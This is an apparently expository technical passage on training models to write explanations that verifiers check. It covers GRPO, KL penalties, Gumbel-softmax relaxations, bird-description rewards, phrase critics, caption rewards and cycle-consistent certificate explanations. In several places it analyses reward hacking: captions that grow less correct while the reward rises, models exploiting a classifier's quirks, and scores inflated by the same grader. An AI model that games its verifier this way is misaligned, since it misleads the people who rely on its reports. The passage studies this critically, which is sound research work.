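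When all the texts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward has no effect on the weights. With a success rate of 0.18, all eight texts are wrong 0.82⁸ = 20% of the time. With a success rate of 0.001, this happens 99% of the time, and only about one group in 125 contains a right answer. GRPO can therefore improve a model on claims it sometimes gets right, but it can hardly teach the model a claim it almost never writes.

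Such silent groups are common. Bay and Yearick took 215,608 mathematics problems on which Llama-3.1-8B had made 64 attempts each, and calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. Even with 64 texts per group, 17% would be. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a training run on mathematics problems, also with eight texts per group, in which groups without any variation appeared in 53.6% of steps early in training and 61.8% late in training. Some increase is expected, since a model that has mastered a problem gets it right every time.

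The DAPO method discards silent groups and samples new ones. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, which used 6,000 one-parameter prompts like the running example instead of a language model, this method learned the hardest prompts fastest but took 3.5 times as many samples. Partial credit is another remedy. The chess reward gave half a point for a win rate about five percentage points off, so a group of wrong estimates could still contain better and worse ones. But because GRPO divides by σ, rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1, so slight noise in a verifier's scores can affect training as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

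### Keeping the text readable

A verifier that checks only the running time will accept "O(n²) O(n²) O(n²)". To stop the model from drifting into such text, trainers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning:

E[R] − β KL(p ‖ p_ref), where KL(p ‖ p_ref) = E[log p(y) − log p_ref(y)]

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much more likely the trained model's texts are under that model than under the reference model. It is zero if the two models agree and grows as the trained model assigns more probability to texts that are improbable under the reference model.

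Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model writes "O(n²)" with probability 0.18. Learning to write it every time adds a penalty of 0.1 × ln(1/0.18) = 0.17 and raises the average reward by 0.82, for a net gain of 0.65. If the model could instead earn the reward with a nonsense word to which the reference gives a probability of one in a million, always using that word would add a penalty of 1.38, which is more than the entire reward. The penalty thus allows corrections that were already fairly likely and discourages very unlikely outputs.

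A heavy penalty also preserves the reference model's mistakes. With β = 1, the best compromise in this example is to write "O(n²)" only 37% of the time. In silent groups, only the penalty acts on the weights. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a test of this on 190 mathematics problems that a model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The KL term dominated the updates, which mainly limited how much the model changed.

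Another way to keep text readable is to reward its resemblance to human writing. Luo and colleagues rewarded captions that helped another network pick out the right image. When they combined this reward with ordinary imitation, training got stuck if the reward's weight was small, and the captions abruptly became less fluent if it was larger. Combining the reward with CIDEr, a measure of how much a caption's wording overlaps with human captions, worked better.

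Neither approach makes up for a verifier that accepts false statements. Moya and colleagues prove that a controller with access only to the model and the verifier's verdicts cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers, and the KL penalty uses only that information.

### One score for a whole paragraph

The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a single reward for the whole text scales every token's gradient by the same factor. Suppose an explanation correctly describes a program's nested loops but then gives the wrong running time. If the whole explanation scores 0 and the baseline is positive, training lowers the probability of the correct description along with that of the error.

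This misplaced penalty cancels out on average, because the same description also appears in texts that get the running time right, but it still adds noise to the gradient estimate. Suppose the explanation also contains 49 independent choices between two equally likely wordings, none of which affects the reward. With the baseline of 0.18, each choice adds a variance of 0.037 to the estimate. Together they add 1.8, thirty times the variance from the running time. Real word choices are neither independent nor evenly balanced, but the noise does grow with the length of the text.

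A checker that marks individual claims can reduce this noise. If a reward applies only to the third sentence, the program can leave out all later tokens, which cannot have affected that sentence. *Text2Grad* goes further and uses written critiques linked to particular spans of text to train a reward model that scores each span separately. Such detailed scoring helps only if the checker correctly locates the source of an error. For example, a false conclusion in the last sentence may follow logically from a mistake in the first.

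### Blending words instead of choosing them

A relaxation lets gradients through by replacing the choice of one word with a weighted blend. A language model first converts each token into a vector called an embedding. The software can pass on 18% of the embedding of "O(n²)" plus 82% of the embedding of "O(n)", instead of choosing one. A slight change in the probabilities then slightly changes the blend, which slightly changes the verifier's score if the verifier is a neural network.

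The model could never write the blend, and the verifier may respond to it differently from either word. Let d be the weight on "O(n²)" and suppose the verifier's score is d². This correctly gives 1 for the right word and 0 for the wrong one. But at d = 0.18 the blend scores 0.032, while the expected reward is 0.18. The gradient through the blend is 0.053, about a third of the correct 0.148.

The straight-through estimator avoids feeding the verifier a blend. The software samples a real word and passes it to the verifier, and only when it computes gradients does it pretend that the output was the vector of probabilities. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, give the formula:

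∇ ≈ (∂f/∂D) · (dπ/dθ)

Here f is the verifier's score, D is the sampled word as a vector with a single 1, and π is the vector of probabilities. The estimate is biased because the slope of f at one word poorly predicts its value at another. With the score d², the estimate is 0.295 when the model samples the right word and 0 when it samples the wrong one, and the average is again 0.053. The variance is 0.013, far below that of the score-function estimates. If f is flat near both words, as it often is for a very confident classifier, the estimate is close to zero whatever the true gradient is.

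Gumbel-softmax puts the randomness inside the blend. Adding independent noise from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to every token's score and taking the largest total is an exact way to sample from the softmax probabilities. The relaxation replaces "take the largest" with a softmax at temperature τ:

softmax((u + G) / τ)

where u holds the token scores and G the noise. In the running example, "O(n²)" trails "O(n)" by 1.52. Suppose the noise favours it by 1, leaving it 0.52 behind. At τ = 1 the blend contains 37% "O(n²)", and at τ = 0.1 only 0.6%, which is nearly a real choice. Wang and Bui note that a lower temperature reduces the bias but increases the variance. Combining the two methods gives the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator, which sends a real word forward and uses the blend only for gradients.

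All of these methods need a verifier that can take a vector of word weights as input and has useful derivatives. Lean does not qualify, because it cannot parse a weighted mix of two formulas. The verifier must also share the model's vocabulary, so that each weight refers to the same token in both networks. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) first assumes a shared vocabulary, then relaxes that assumption, and tracks the distance between blended and real embeddings as a source of error. Nel's *GRADE* (2026) proposes the straight-through Gumbel-softmax as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human preferences, where the reward already comes from a neural network.

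### A generator that writes clues for a classifier

*Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation* (Latcinnik and Berant, 2020) used the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator to train explanations. A language model reads a multiple-choice question and writes a few words, which a classifier uses to pick an answer. Without example explanations to copy, the language model is trained to increase the probability the classifier gives to the right answer.

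They first tested the method on 7,625 questions of the form "What is a dog?", with six categories such as mammal and fish as possible answers. The language model had to produce a single word. The method reached 84.0% accuracy, compared with 86.5% for a network that answered directly. Without the straight-through step, accuracy fell to 61.0%, while removing only the Gumbel noise left it at 84.7%. At least on this task, accuracy depended on giving the classifier real words during training, as it would get at test time.

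A second problem, on harder commonsense questions, was that the classifier learned to ignore the generated words, which were meaningless. This classifier was a strong language model that also received the question, and its accuracy was 70.0% with or without the words. Latcinnik and Berant therefore added a much weaker classifier that doesn't receive the question and only compares the embeddings of the generated words with those of each answer. With both classifiers and five generated words, accuracy was 70.9%. It fell to 60.7% when they blanked out the words, so the strong classifier was now using them.

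The resulting explanations are lists of words. When asked what would use a musical instrument, one version of the model wrote "band orchestra music concert sing". In versions that wrote three words one after another, 63% of the words were repeats. A KL penalty and a separate penalty on repetition cut this to 19%, but accuracy with the weak classifier alone dropped from 54.0% to 49.0%. The classifier could also pick the right answer when the explanation didn't support it. For a question about when a hostess always smiled, the model wrote "dinner eat serve food meals", and the classifier still picked "welcome guests". The objective rewards words that lead to the right answer, whether or not they make a true statement.

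Latcinnik and Berant chose their estimator over REINFORCE based on earlier work. Hase and colleagues tried both kinds of method on one objective, which rewarded explanations that helped a simulator without giving the answer away. Their relaxation used greedy decoding, with a softmax for the gradients, and they found REINFORCE unstable. On commonsense questions, one model's score rose from −1.3 to 3.1 with the relaxation and fell to −9.2 with REINFORCE. But only one of the relaxation's four changes across models and datasets was statistically significant. These were small models from 2020, so the results are weak evidence about GRPO with today's models.

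### Passing on the hidden states

Another way to let gradients flow is to give the predictor the explanation's hidden representation instead of its words. *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (Majumder, Camburu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that picks out important parts of the input, gets relevant background knowledge about them from another model, writes an explanation and then predicts the answer. The predictor receives a representation of the input and the final hidden representation of the explanation, so every step is differentiable and the whole system can be trained together.

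This has the same problem as the consistency loss. The prediction loss improves a vector that can carry the answer whatever the words are, while the model learns the wording by imitating human explanations. On e-SNLI, human raters scored the explanations 94.9 out of 100, compared with 85.3 for the best earlier system, but these ratings do not show that the predictor relied on what the words said. Majumder and colleagues also altered the inputs and found that explanations and answers tended to change together. They treat this as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and a vector that influenced both would pass the same test.

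The pieces of background knowledge in their system also remain hidden states during training, and the system turns them into words only afterwards. However, the model that produces them is frozen, so training cannot change how its hidden states relate to its words. Training can change only what the system queries that model about and which pieces it selects. Freezing the model limits how far the hidden states and words can diverge, but it also means that the objective cannot correct a false piece of knowledge. In a version without human explanations to imitate, the selected pieces served as the explanation and scored 88.3 on e-SNLI.

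### Filtering, rewriting and choosing

Trainers can also use a verifier without estimating any gradient of its reward. The simplest way is to sample many explanations, keep those that pass, and fine-tune the model on them by teacher forcing. This takes about 5.6 samples per kept explanation in the running example, and about 1,000 when the success rate is 0.001.

For any one prompt, filtering and reinforcement learning with a 0-or-1 reward take their first step in the same direction. The average gradient over the accepted texts is E[R ∇log p] / E[R], which is the score-function gradient divided by the success rate. After that the methods diverge, because the filtered texts come from the old model while reinforcement learning keeps sampling new texts. Filtering also makes no use of the rejected texts, and it keeps any flaws that the verifier does not check.

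If a model almost never writes a correct claim, a person, a stronger model or a program can rewrite its explanation until it passes, and the model then trains on the corrected version. For selection sort, a program could replace "O(n)" with "O(n²)", but the surrounding sentences would also need to change if they claimed that the code has only one loop. The model then learns from text it might not have written itself, so this method has the usual weakness of teacher forcing. The later experiments on predicting a model's behaviour include a comparison of rewriting with reinforcement learning.

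*Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training* (Renard, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) combines rewriting with both gradients and reinforcement learning. The task is to link the opening of a story to a later passage in eight tokens, and a language model judges how probable the resulting text is. The judge's gradient is used to find single-token changes that might raise the score. The judge then scores the best candidates exactly, and an edited text replaces the original only if it scores higher. GRPO trains on the result. With the same number of forward passes through the judge, this method produced better best-of-eight completions than ordinary GRPO in all five training runs, though average scores were about the same. GRPO's gradient estimate is biased because the edited texts are not samples from the model, but a faulty edit cannot earn a false reward because the reward comes from the judge's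 exact score.

Preference training uses pairs consisting of a better and a worse explanation of the same input. A common loss, from direct preference optimisation (DPO), is

−log sigmoid(β [log(p(y₊) / p_ref(y₊)) − log(p(y₋) / p_ref(y₋))])

where y₊ is the better text and y₋ the worse. It falls as the model raises the probability of y₊ relative to y₋, compared with the reference model. For a single pair, the gradient points along ∇log p(y₊) − ∇log p(y₋), the same contrast between right and wrong texts as in GRPO. The verifier only has to rank two texts. But the loss depends solely on the difference between them, so it can fall even while both become less likely. A group of eight samples in the running example contains a usable pair 80% of the time. The other 20% are the silent groups again.

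The last option leaves the model unchanged and uses the verifier when someone asks for an explanation: the software generates several explanations and shows one that passes. If each attempt has a 0.18 chance of being right, at least one of eight is right 80% of the time, and at least one of sixteen 96% of the time. At a success rate of 0.001, eight attempts produce a right explanation less than 1% of the time. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, point out that such methods are limited to what the base model can write and are vulnerable to reward hacking when the reward model is imperfect. Anyone who uses the model without the verifier gets the same explanations as before.

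The routes compare as follows:

| Route | What the verifier must do | Bias and variance | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-function gradient with a baseline | Return a number for each sampled text | Unbiased, but with high variance that grows with length | Many samples and checks |
| GRPO | Return a number for each text in a group | Baseline reduces variance; dividing by σ changes the weight of each prompt; unanimous groups give no signal | A group of samples and checks per prompt at every step |
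| Straight-through and Gumbel-softmax | Be a differentiable network that accepts word weights over the same vocabulary | Biased, usually with lower variance; temperature trades one for the other | Computing gradients through the verifier as well as the model |
| Passing on hidden states | Be a differentiable network that reads hidden states | Exact gradients, but for a loss that does not score the words | Little extra computation |
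| Filtering and fine-tuning | Accept or reject each text | Favours what the model already writes; ignores failures | About 1/p samples for each accepted text |
| Rewriting and fine-tuning | Accept or reject each corrected text | Low variance, but biased towards the editor's way of writing | A competent editor |
| Preference pairs | Rank two texts | Trains relative probabilities, so both texts can become less likely | Finding a better and a worse text for each prompt |
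| Selection at inference | Score texts at the time of use | No gradient to estimate; limited by what the model can write | Several samples and checks for every explanation |

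## Bird descriptions rewarded by a sentence classifier

In 2016, Hendricks and colleagues used the score-function gradient to train a network to explain why a photograph shows a particular bird species. A second network, the verifier, received the explanation without the photograph and tried to identify the species. An explanation could earn a reward by identifying the species and still describe the bird wrongly, a weakness that captioning researchers were still working on in 2026.

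The explanations were meant to be accurate about the photograph and specific to the species. For example, "large bird with a white neck and black back in the water" fits a western grebe but also a Laysan albatross. Mentioning the grebe's red eye distinguishes the two.

Hendricks and colleagues distinguish justifying a decision from reporting how a system made it. "This is a western grebe because it has red eyes" is a justification, while an introspective explanation would say that a certain filter in the network had a high activation. They chose justifications because people who don't know how vision systems work find them more useful. Their explanations aim to be correct and plausible, but not faithful to how the system made its decision. An image classifier has already picked the species, and nothing in the training checks whether the classifier relied on the red eyes.

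### The objective

The dataset has 11,788 photographs of 200 North American species, with five human-written sentences for each photograph. The sentences were written to describe the birds, not to explain how to identify them. A recurrent network generates the explanation from the image features and the species name. At test time, the species name comes from the image classifier, which is right 84% of the time.

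The training loss is

L = −log p(w* | I, C) − λ E[p(C | w)]

Here I is the photograph, C the true species, w* a human sentence and w a sentence sampled from the model. The first term trains the model to imitate the human sentence, using teacher forcing. The second is the reward, the probability a classifier assigns to the true species given only the sampled sentence.

Hendricks and colleagues trained this sentence classifier on human-written sentences and then froze it, so the two networks could not develop a private code together. The model could still learn to exploit the classifier's existing quirks. The reward also does not control for sentences that give the answer away; later work on predicting a model's behaviour introduced such a control.

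### What the reward changed

To separate the effect of the reward from that of the species label, they compared five models:

| Input | Reward | Overlap with sentences for the photograph (CIDEr) | Class similarity | Class rank | Experts' mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species only | No | 43.8 | 42.60 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Photograph only | No | 42.0 | 35.3 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Photograph only | Yes | 51.9 | 43.61 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
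| Photograph and species | No | 44.7 | 40.86 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Photograph and species | Yes | 56.7 | 52.25 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

Class similarity measures how much a sentence's wording overlaps with all the human sentences about the pictured bird's species. Class rank is the position of the true species when all 200 species are ordered by this overlap, so lower is better. For the last column, two experienced bird watchers ranked the five models' sentences for 91 photographs, with 1 as the best explanation.

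The reward clearly made the wording more specific to the species. For the model with both inputs, class similarity rose from 40.86 to 52.25 and class rank improved from 17.69 to 13.12. The experts' rankings are much weaker evidence. The mean rank they gave this model improved from 2.97 to 2.78 with the reward, but under random ranking the difference between two models would have a standard deviation of about 0.2. The experts also gave the worst mean rank to the model that had the reward but not the species label.

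The rise in CIDEr doesn't show that the explanations also became more accurate about the photographs, because a model can score well without receiving the photograph. The model that received only the species, and so wrote the same sentence for every photograph of it, scored higher on CIDEr than the model that received only the photograph.

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, later found that even training directly on CIDEr can make captions less accurate. In three of the five captioning models they compared, it increased the share of captions that named an object that wasn't in the image. The largest increase was from 8.4% to 13.6%. The share stayed the same in one model and fell slightly in the other.

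### Better than people at satisfying the classifier

The sentence classifier identified the species from only 22% of human-written sentences it had not seen. That is far above the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 species, but low for a verifier. The same classifier identified the species from 59.13% of the fully trained model's explanations, compared with 22.32% for the model given only the photograph and trained without the reward.

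Much of this gap could arise without the model exploiting flaws in the classifier. Many human sentences, such as one about a white bird with grey wings, fit several species, so a model that learned to mention distinctive features could outscore them. The model also received as input the species label that its sentence had to convey.

The model may instead have learned which words this classifier associates with each species, whether or not a person would do the same. The 59.13% score isn't enough to tell which happened, because the model was trained to raise it. Hendricks and colleagues recognised the problem and did not use the classifier as their main measure, calling it unfair to models trained without it.

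Luo and colleagues ran the kind of test that could help in their work on captions that pick out one image from a similar pair. They scored captions with the network that supplied the reward and with a separately trained network of the same design. The reward network chose the right image for 79.75% of the trained model's captions and 74.30% of human captions. The results were almost the same with the second network, at 79.14% for the model's captions and 74.14% for human ones.

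Human raters gave the opposite result. At least four out of five raters chose the right image for 82.38% of human captions, but for only 64.63% of the trained model's. The reward still helped, since the same captioning model trained on CIDEr alone reached only 55.95%. So this kind of reward can make text more informative to people while greatly overestimating how informative it is, and testing with a second network of the same design may not reveal the overestimate.

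### A reward that ignores the photograph

The reward p(C | w) depends on the species and the sentence but not on the photograph. If it were the only term in the loss, the model would do best by writing the same sentence for every bird of a species, the one the classifier recognises most easily. Only the imitation term makes the explanation depend on the individual bird.

Suppose a photograph of a downy woodpecker shows no red spot on the head, but the network can't see this clearly. Human sentences for photographs that look the same to it mention a red spot 10% of the time. Mentioning the spot raises the classifier's probability for the right species from 0.2 to 0.6. If the model mentions it with probability p, the part of the loss that depends on this choice is

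−0.1 log p − 0.9 log(1 − p) − 0.4 λ p

Without the reward, the loss is lowest at p = 0.1, which matches the human sentences. With λ = 1, the best p is 0.15. With λ = 4, it is 0.5, so the model would mention a red spot for half of such photographs because the spot is typical of the species.

In practice, the photograph had some influence on the description. Hendricks and colleagues show two woodpecker photographs, one with a red spot and one without, and their full model mentioned the spot only for the first. But when they gave the model a photograph of a cliff swallow labelled as a painted bunting, a brightly coloured species, it described a red belly and a blue head. The species label alone could have caused this error, so the example does not isolate the effect of the reward. It does suggest that when the image classifier is wrong, as it is for about one photograph in six, the explanation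 may supply features that make the wrong answer look right.

### The phrase critic

A year later, the same group (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2017) acknowledged in *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* that the reward "only weakly" constrains the model to mention features present in the image. In one of their examples, the 2016 model describes a pigeon guillemot's beak as orange, though it is black in the photograph.

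Their solution, which Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, describe in full, is to check each feature against the photograph:

1. The 2016 model samples 100 explanations for the photograph.
2. A set of grammatical rules extracts the attribute phrases from each one, such as "red beak" or "feathers are speckled".
3. A grounding model, trained on a large set of general photographs with labelled regions, finds the region that best matches each phrase and scores the match.
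4. The phrase critic, a small neural network, combines the phrases, regions and match scores into one relevance score for the whole explanation.
5. The system discards explanations that the 2016 model considers too improbable and shows the remaining one with the highest relevance score.

The critic is needed because the match scores aren't comparable with each other. A correct match for "yellow belly" can score far below a correct match for "yellow eye" because a belly has less definite edges. Without the improbability filter, the critic would accept a sentence that mentions the same long neck twice.

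To train the critic, they paired true sentences with false ones made by swapping colours, sizes or body parts, so that "red head" might become "black head". Sentences borrowed from other photographs had worked less well, because they were often either obviously wrong or accidentally true. For each pair the loss is

max(0, S_false − S_true + 1)

where S is the critic's score. If the true sentence scores 1.5 and the false one 0.8, the loss is 0.3. It reaches zero once the true sentence is ahead by at least 1.

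For the evaluation, crowdworkers judged whether the features in the chosen sentences were visible in 2,000 test photographs:

| How the system chose among the 100 sentences | Correct phrases | Fully correct sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable under the 2016 model | 76.64% | 52.10% |
| Highest average match score | 76.32% | 49.85% |
| Highest phrase-critic score | 77.96% | 61.97% |

Nearly half of the sentences chosen by probability alone contained at least one feature that the crowdworkers did not see. It is unclear how many of these false features the reward caused, because there was no comparison with a model trained without it. The critic raised the share of fully correct sentences by about ten percentage points, or about eight according to figures in the paper's text.

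The gain for individual phrases was only 1.3 points. It was much larger in a test of 100 photographs for the 2017 version, where the share of correct attributes was 79% without the critic and 85% with it. Hendricks and colleagues suggest that whole sentences improved more than phrases because the critic learned to compare whole sentences. The critic may also have favoured sentences with fewer claims. If errors were independent, the percentages in the table would imply about two and a half phrases per sentence without the critic and about two with it.

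The critic's mistakes probably limited the result more than a shortage of good sentences did, because 100 samples will usually include a correct one. In one failure, it accepted "red beak" for a black-beaked bird holding a red fruit. The critic was still much more accurate than the match scores alone. On a separate dataset of captions, some of which contained one wrong word, a version of the critic trained for the task classified captions correctly 87.00% of the time, compared with 56.68% for the grounding model.

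The phrase critic is an example of selection at inference, and its scores never trained the model that wrote the explanations.

### Later rewards for usefulness

*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stronger form of the 2016 reward. It rewards an image caption if a language model that cannot see the image can use the caption to answer multiple-choice questions about the image. Unlike the species classifier, this reward checks facts, but only those the questions cover. A caption that gets the colour of a frisbee wrong loses reward only if one of the questions is about the colour.

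Those details can cause trouble. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, trained with a usefulness reward of this kind and found that the captions became markedly less correct late in training while the reward kept rising. They added a second reward, which splits the caption into small claims and has a vision model check each one against the image. On a benchmark of images containing text, they compared the effects of the two rewards:

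| Training | Questions answered from the caption | Correctness of the caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.16 | 82.32 |
| Reward for usefulness | 47.90 | 81.93 |
| Reward for correctness | 40.45 | 83.55 |
| Both rewards | 55.34 | 83.09 |

The differences in correctness are small, and on a chart benchmark the usefulness reward alone improved correctness slightly. The 2-billion-parameter model being trained also checked the claims, so its checks may have repeated some of its visual mistakes.

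Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) report similarly mixed results for usefulness rewards in *CapRL++*. Their image captions covered much more of the content, scoring 73.7 instead of 59.3, and were slightly more factual. On one video benchmark, coverage rose from 33.4% to 45.4%, but the share of statements that matched the reference descriptions fell from 89.4% to 82.3%. They attribute the drop partly to occasional false statements and partly to true details missing from the references.

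Rewarding truth alone has the opposite weakness, as the drop to 40.45 in the comparison above shows. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, point out that a model can avoid a penalty for absent objects by naming fewer objects. They instead reward a balance of precision P, the share of named objects that are present, and recall R, the share of present objects that the caption names:

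F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For an image with five objects, a caption that names only one object and gets it right has perfect precision but an F1 of 0.33. A caption that names five objects and gets four right has an F1 of 0.8.

*Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further by first checking each claim in a caption against the video. Only the supported claims can then count towards covering the reference description. Under this rule, mentioning the woodpecker's missing red spot would earn no credit, even if the spot is typical of the species.

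## Explanations of formal proofs checked by rebuilding the proof record

The bird classifier had to recover only the species from each explanation. A stricter test would require recovering the entire input being explained, which is impractical for a photograph but possible for a short, structured record. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) tries this on the records that formal verification produces.

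Formal verification uses a program to prove whether a system obeys a rule. The systems here are financial compliance workflows, which move a case through named states such as SanctionsScreening and CollateralCheck. The program returns a verdict, YES or NO, and a certificate that records the evidence. To show that the system can reach a certain state, the certificate may give a path to it. A "lasso" certificate gives a path into a loop that can repeat forever, and an inductive invariant is a set of states that the system never leaves. The study covers 207 named states and twelve categories, one for each pairing of six certificate kinds with two verdicts.

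Auditors must act on these certificates, but few can read them. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore trained one network to turn a certificate C into an English explanation E. A second network reads only E and writes a certificate C′. An ordinary program, the symbolic verifier, then compares C′ with C. This tests cycle consistency, meaning that C′ should match C.

Rodriguez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if the certificate can be rebuilt from it. In this report's terms, such an explanation is correct and complete about its input. Rebuilding the certificate does not test how the first network arrived at its wording.

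### Scoring the rebuilt certificate

The verifier splits each certificate into a set of facts, F(C). Each fact pairs a role with a value, such as "second state on the path: SanctionsScreening". Two fractions then compare the sets:

Soundness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C′)|

Completeness = |F(C) ∩ F(C′)| / |F(C)|

Soundness and completeness are the precision and recall of the rebuilt certificate. Suppose C contains the path KYCVerification → SanctionsScreening → CollateralCheck → SettlementFinal, with SettlementFinal as the target. This gives five facts, one for each of the four positions and one for the target. If the explanation replaces CollateralCheck with CreditCheck, which isn't in the certificate, and the second network copies the error, four of the five rebuilt facts are right, so soundness and completeness are both 0.8. In the headline results, an explanation with any wrong fact counts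 as unsound.

Omissions are harder to score. Rodriguez and colleagues consider a reachability explanation sound even if it skips some intermediate states, because it asserts nothing false. But the verifier compares paths position by position. If the explanation leaves out SanctionsScreening, the later states move up one place and only two of the four rebuilt facts match, so soundness is 0.5. Such omissions caused 14 of the 42 failures in the final test.

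The fact sets also omit information an auditor would want. The published extraction rules do not include the verdict, so an explanation with the verdict NO instead of YES could apparently still count as sound. The example certificates also do not identify the rule being tested, and the reference explanations refer only to "the property", as in "Verdict: YES for property 'the property'".

### Copying names from the certificate

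A network that writes freely may name a state that isn't in the certificate. To discourage this, the first network uses a pointer-generator, a design from *Get To The Point* (2017), which introduced it for summarising text. At each step the network mixes two distributions:

P(w) = p_gen P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) P_copy(w)

P_vocab covers the whole vocabulary, while P_copy covers only tokens in the certificate. The network also computes p_gen, the weight on P_vocab, and P_copy gets the remaining weight, 1 − p_gen. Suppose p_gen is 0.05 where a state name belongs. If CreditCheck isn't in the certificate and P_vocab gives it a probability of 0.2, its final probability is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. If P_vocab gives SanctionsScreening 0.3 and P_copy gives it 0.9, its final probability is 0.05 × 0.3 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.87. Rodriguez and colleagues report that p_gen was close to 0 for state names and close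 to 1 for the English around them.

Copying makes invented names unlikely, but they are still possible because the vocabulary of 543 tokens includes all 207 states. Copying also doesn't help put real names in the right place. In 20 of the 42 failures, the explanation assigned a state to the wrong role. In one example, the certificate lists RegCheck only among the base states of an inductive proof, but the explanation also lists it among the step states.

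### Whether the comparison trains the first network

The training loss is

L = L_recon + 2 L_cycle + L_unk

L_recon is an ordinary loss for imitating a reference explanation, and L_unk penalises unknown tokens. L_cycle combines a measure of how well the tokens of C′ match those of C with the mismatch that the symbolic verifier finds between fact sets.

Neither part can train the first network without an extra technique, because the text between the two networks is discrete and a comparison of fact sets has no derivative. Rodriguez and colleagues write that "surrogate reconstruction losses" make the check differentiable. A surrogate could give the second network a gradient, but Rodriguez and colleagues do not explain how that gradient passes through the text to the first. They describe neither a score-function gradient nor a relaxation of the kind discussed earlier, so it is unclear whether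 L_cycle changed the first network's explanations at all.

Their use of teacher forcing adds to the uncertainty. Early in training, the first network predicts every word from the reference text, and the share of words predicted this way falls steadily to half. They do not say whether the second network reads these predictions or text the first network wrote unaided. If it reads the predictions, then even if the gradient worked, the objective would partly score text that the first network would not produce in use.

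The training curves do not show whether L_cycle contributed to training. The mismatch found by the verifier levelled off near 0.30 after about ten of the fifty epochs, while the other losses kept falling. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this floor to information lost in English, but the second network recovered 98% of the facts from the reference explanations, which are also in English. A loss that could not update the weights could level off in the same way, once training on the other losses had reduced it as far as it could. Training once without L_cycle would show what it contributes, but Rodriguez and colleagues report no such run.

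Imitation was essential because an untrained first network writes gibberish, from which the second network can learn nothing about certificates. The training set therefore pairs 5,841 certificates with reference explanations, which a program generated from 48 templates, four for each category. When Rodriguez and colleagues later set the weight on L_recon to zero, leaving only the cycle loss and a reward for fluency, the first network's text drifted until the second network could no longer process it, and the cycle collapsed within one or two epochs. This contradicts their suggestion elsewhere that cycle consistency could be the sole training signal.

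*CycleGT* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2020), an earlier system that cycles between data and text, uses one network, the writer, to turn a small graph of facts into text and another to turn text into a graph. Guo and colleagues note that the loss reaches only the second network in each cycle, so they alternate between two cycles. Going from graph to text and back trains the network that extracts facts, while going from text to graph and back trains the writer, which learns by teacher forcing to predict a real sentence from the facts extracted from it. This writer came close to one trained on matched pairs (BLEU of 55.5 against 56.4). *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training* (Wang, Collins and colleagues, 2023) used the same alternation and came close to full supervision, starting from only 100 matched pairs. In both systems, the loss that trains the writer scores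 real sentences, not the sentences the writer generates.

Reinforcement learning does let the reader's success train the writer. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, had a chemistry model describe a molecule x in a text y. The reward is the average log-probability that a frozen copy of the model gives to the tokens of x after reading y:

R(y) = (1/L) Σ_i log p(x_i | x_<i, y)

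where L is the number of tokens in x. GRPO then raises the probability of descriptions from which the copy can better rebuild the molecule. This needs no reference descriptions. For one model, ChemDFM, the share of molecules rebuilt exactly rose from 17.0% to 23.9%. Overlap with human descriptions also rose, from 0.286 to 0.447 on BLEU-2, although the reward never used them. *RTMol* (2025) likewise rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction.

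A model can earn a reconstruction reward by copying the input into the description. Kong and colleagues discourage this with a separate reward for the right format. The certificate explanations come fairly close to copying anyway, since many are lists of states joined by a little English. The proof record is easy to rebuild from such a list, but the list may not help an auditor understand why the evidence supports the verdict.

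### Most of the gain came from selection

Rodriguez and colleagues tested the system on 420 new certificates and compared it with prompted language models. They paired GPT-4o, GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in all sixteen combinations, with one model writing the explanation and the other rebuilding the certificate from it.

| System | Sound explanations |
|---|---|
| Trained networks, best single decoding setting | 61.7% |
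| Trained networks, best setting for each category | 78.6% |
| Trained networks, router choosing among 37 settings | 90.0% |
| Trained networks, held-out template test | 82.4% |
| Prompted language models, worst pair | 65.3% |
| Prompted language models, best pair | 76.1% |

With a single decoding setting, the trained networks did worse than all sixteen prompted pairs. They beat the best pair only when the setting could vary between certificates. The margin was narrow with the best setting for each category and 13.9 points when a router chose the setting. For some categories, the router always uses the setting that did best on separate validation data. For the rest, it runs all 37 settings on each certificate and keeps the result with the highest completeness, as judged by the second network and the verifier. This is legitimate in deployed software because the certificate is available whenever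 someone wants it explained. However, the same second network and verifier also grade the result, so the score rises whether the router finds a better explanation or one that the second network happens to interpret well.

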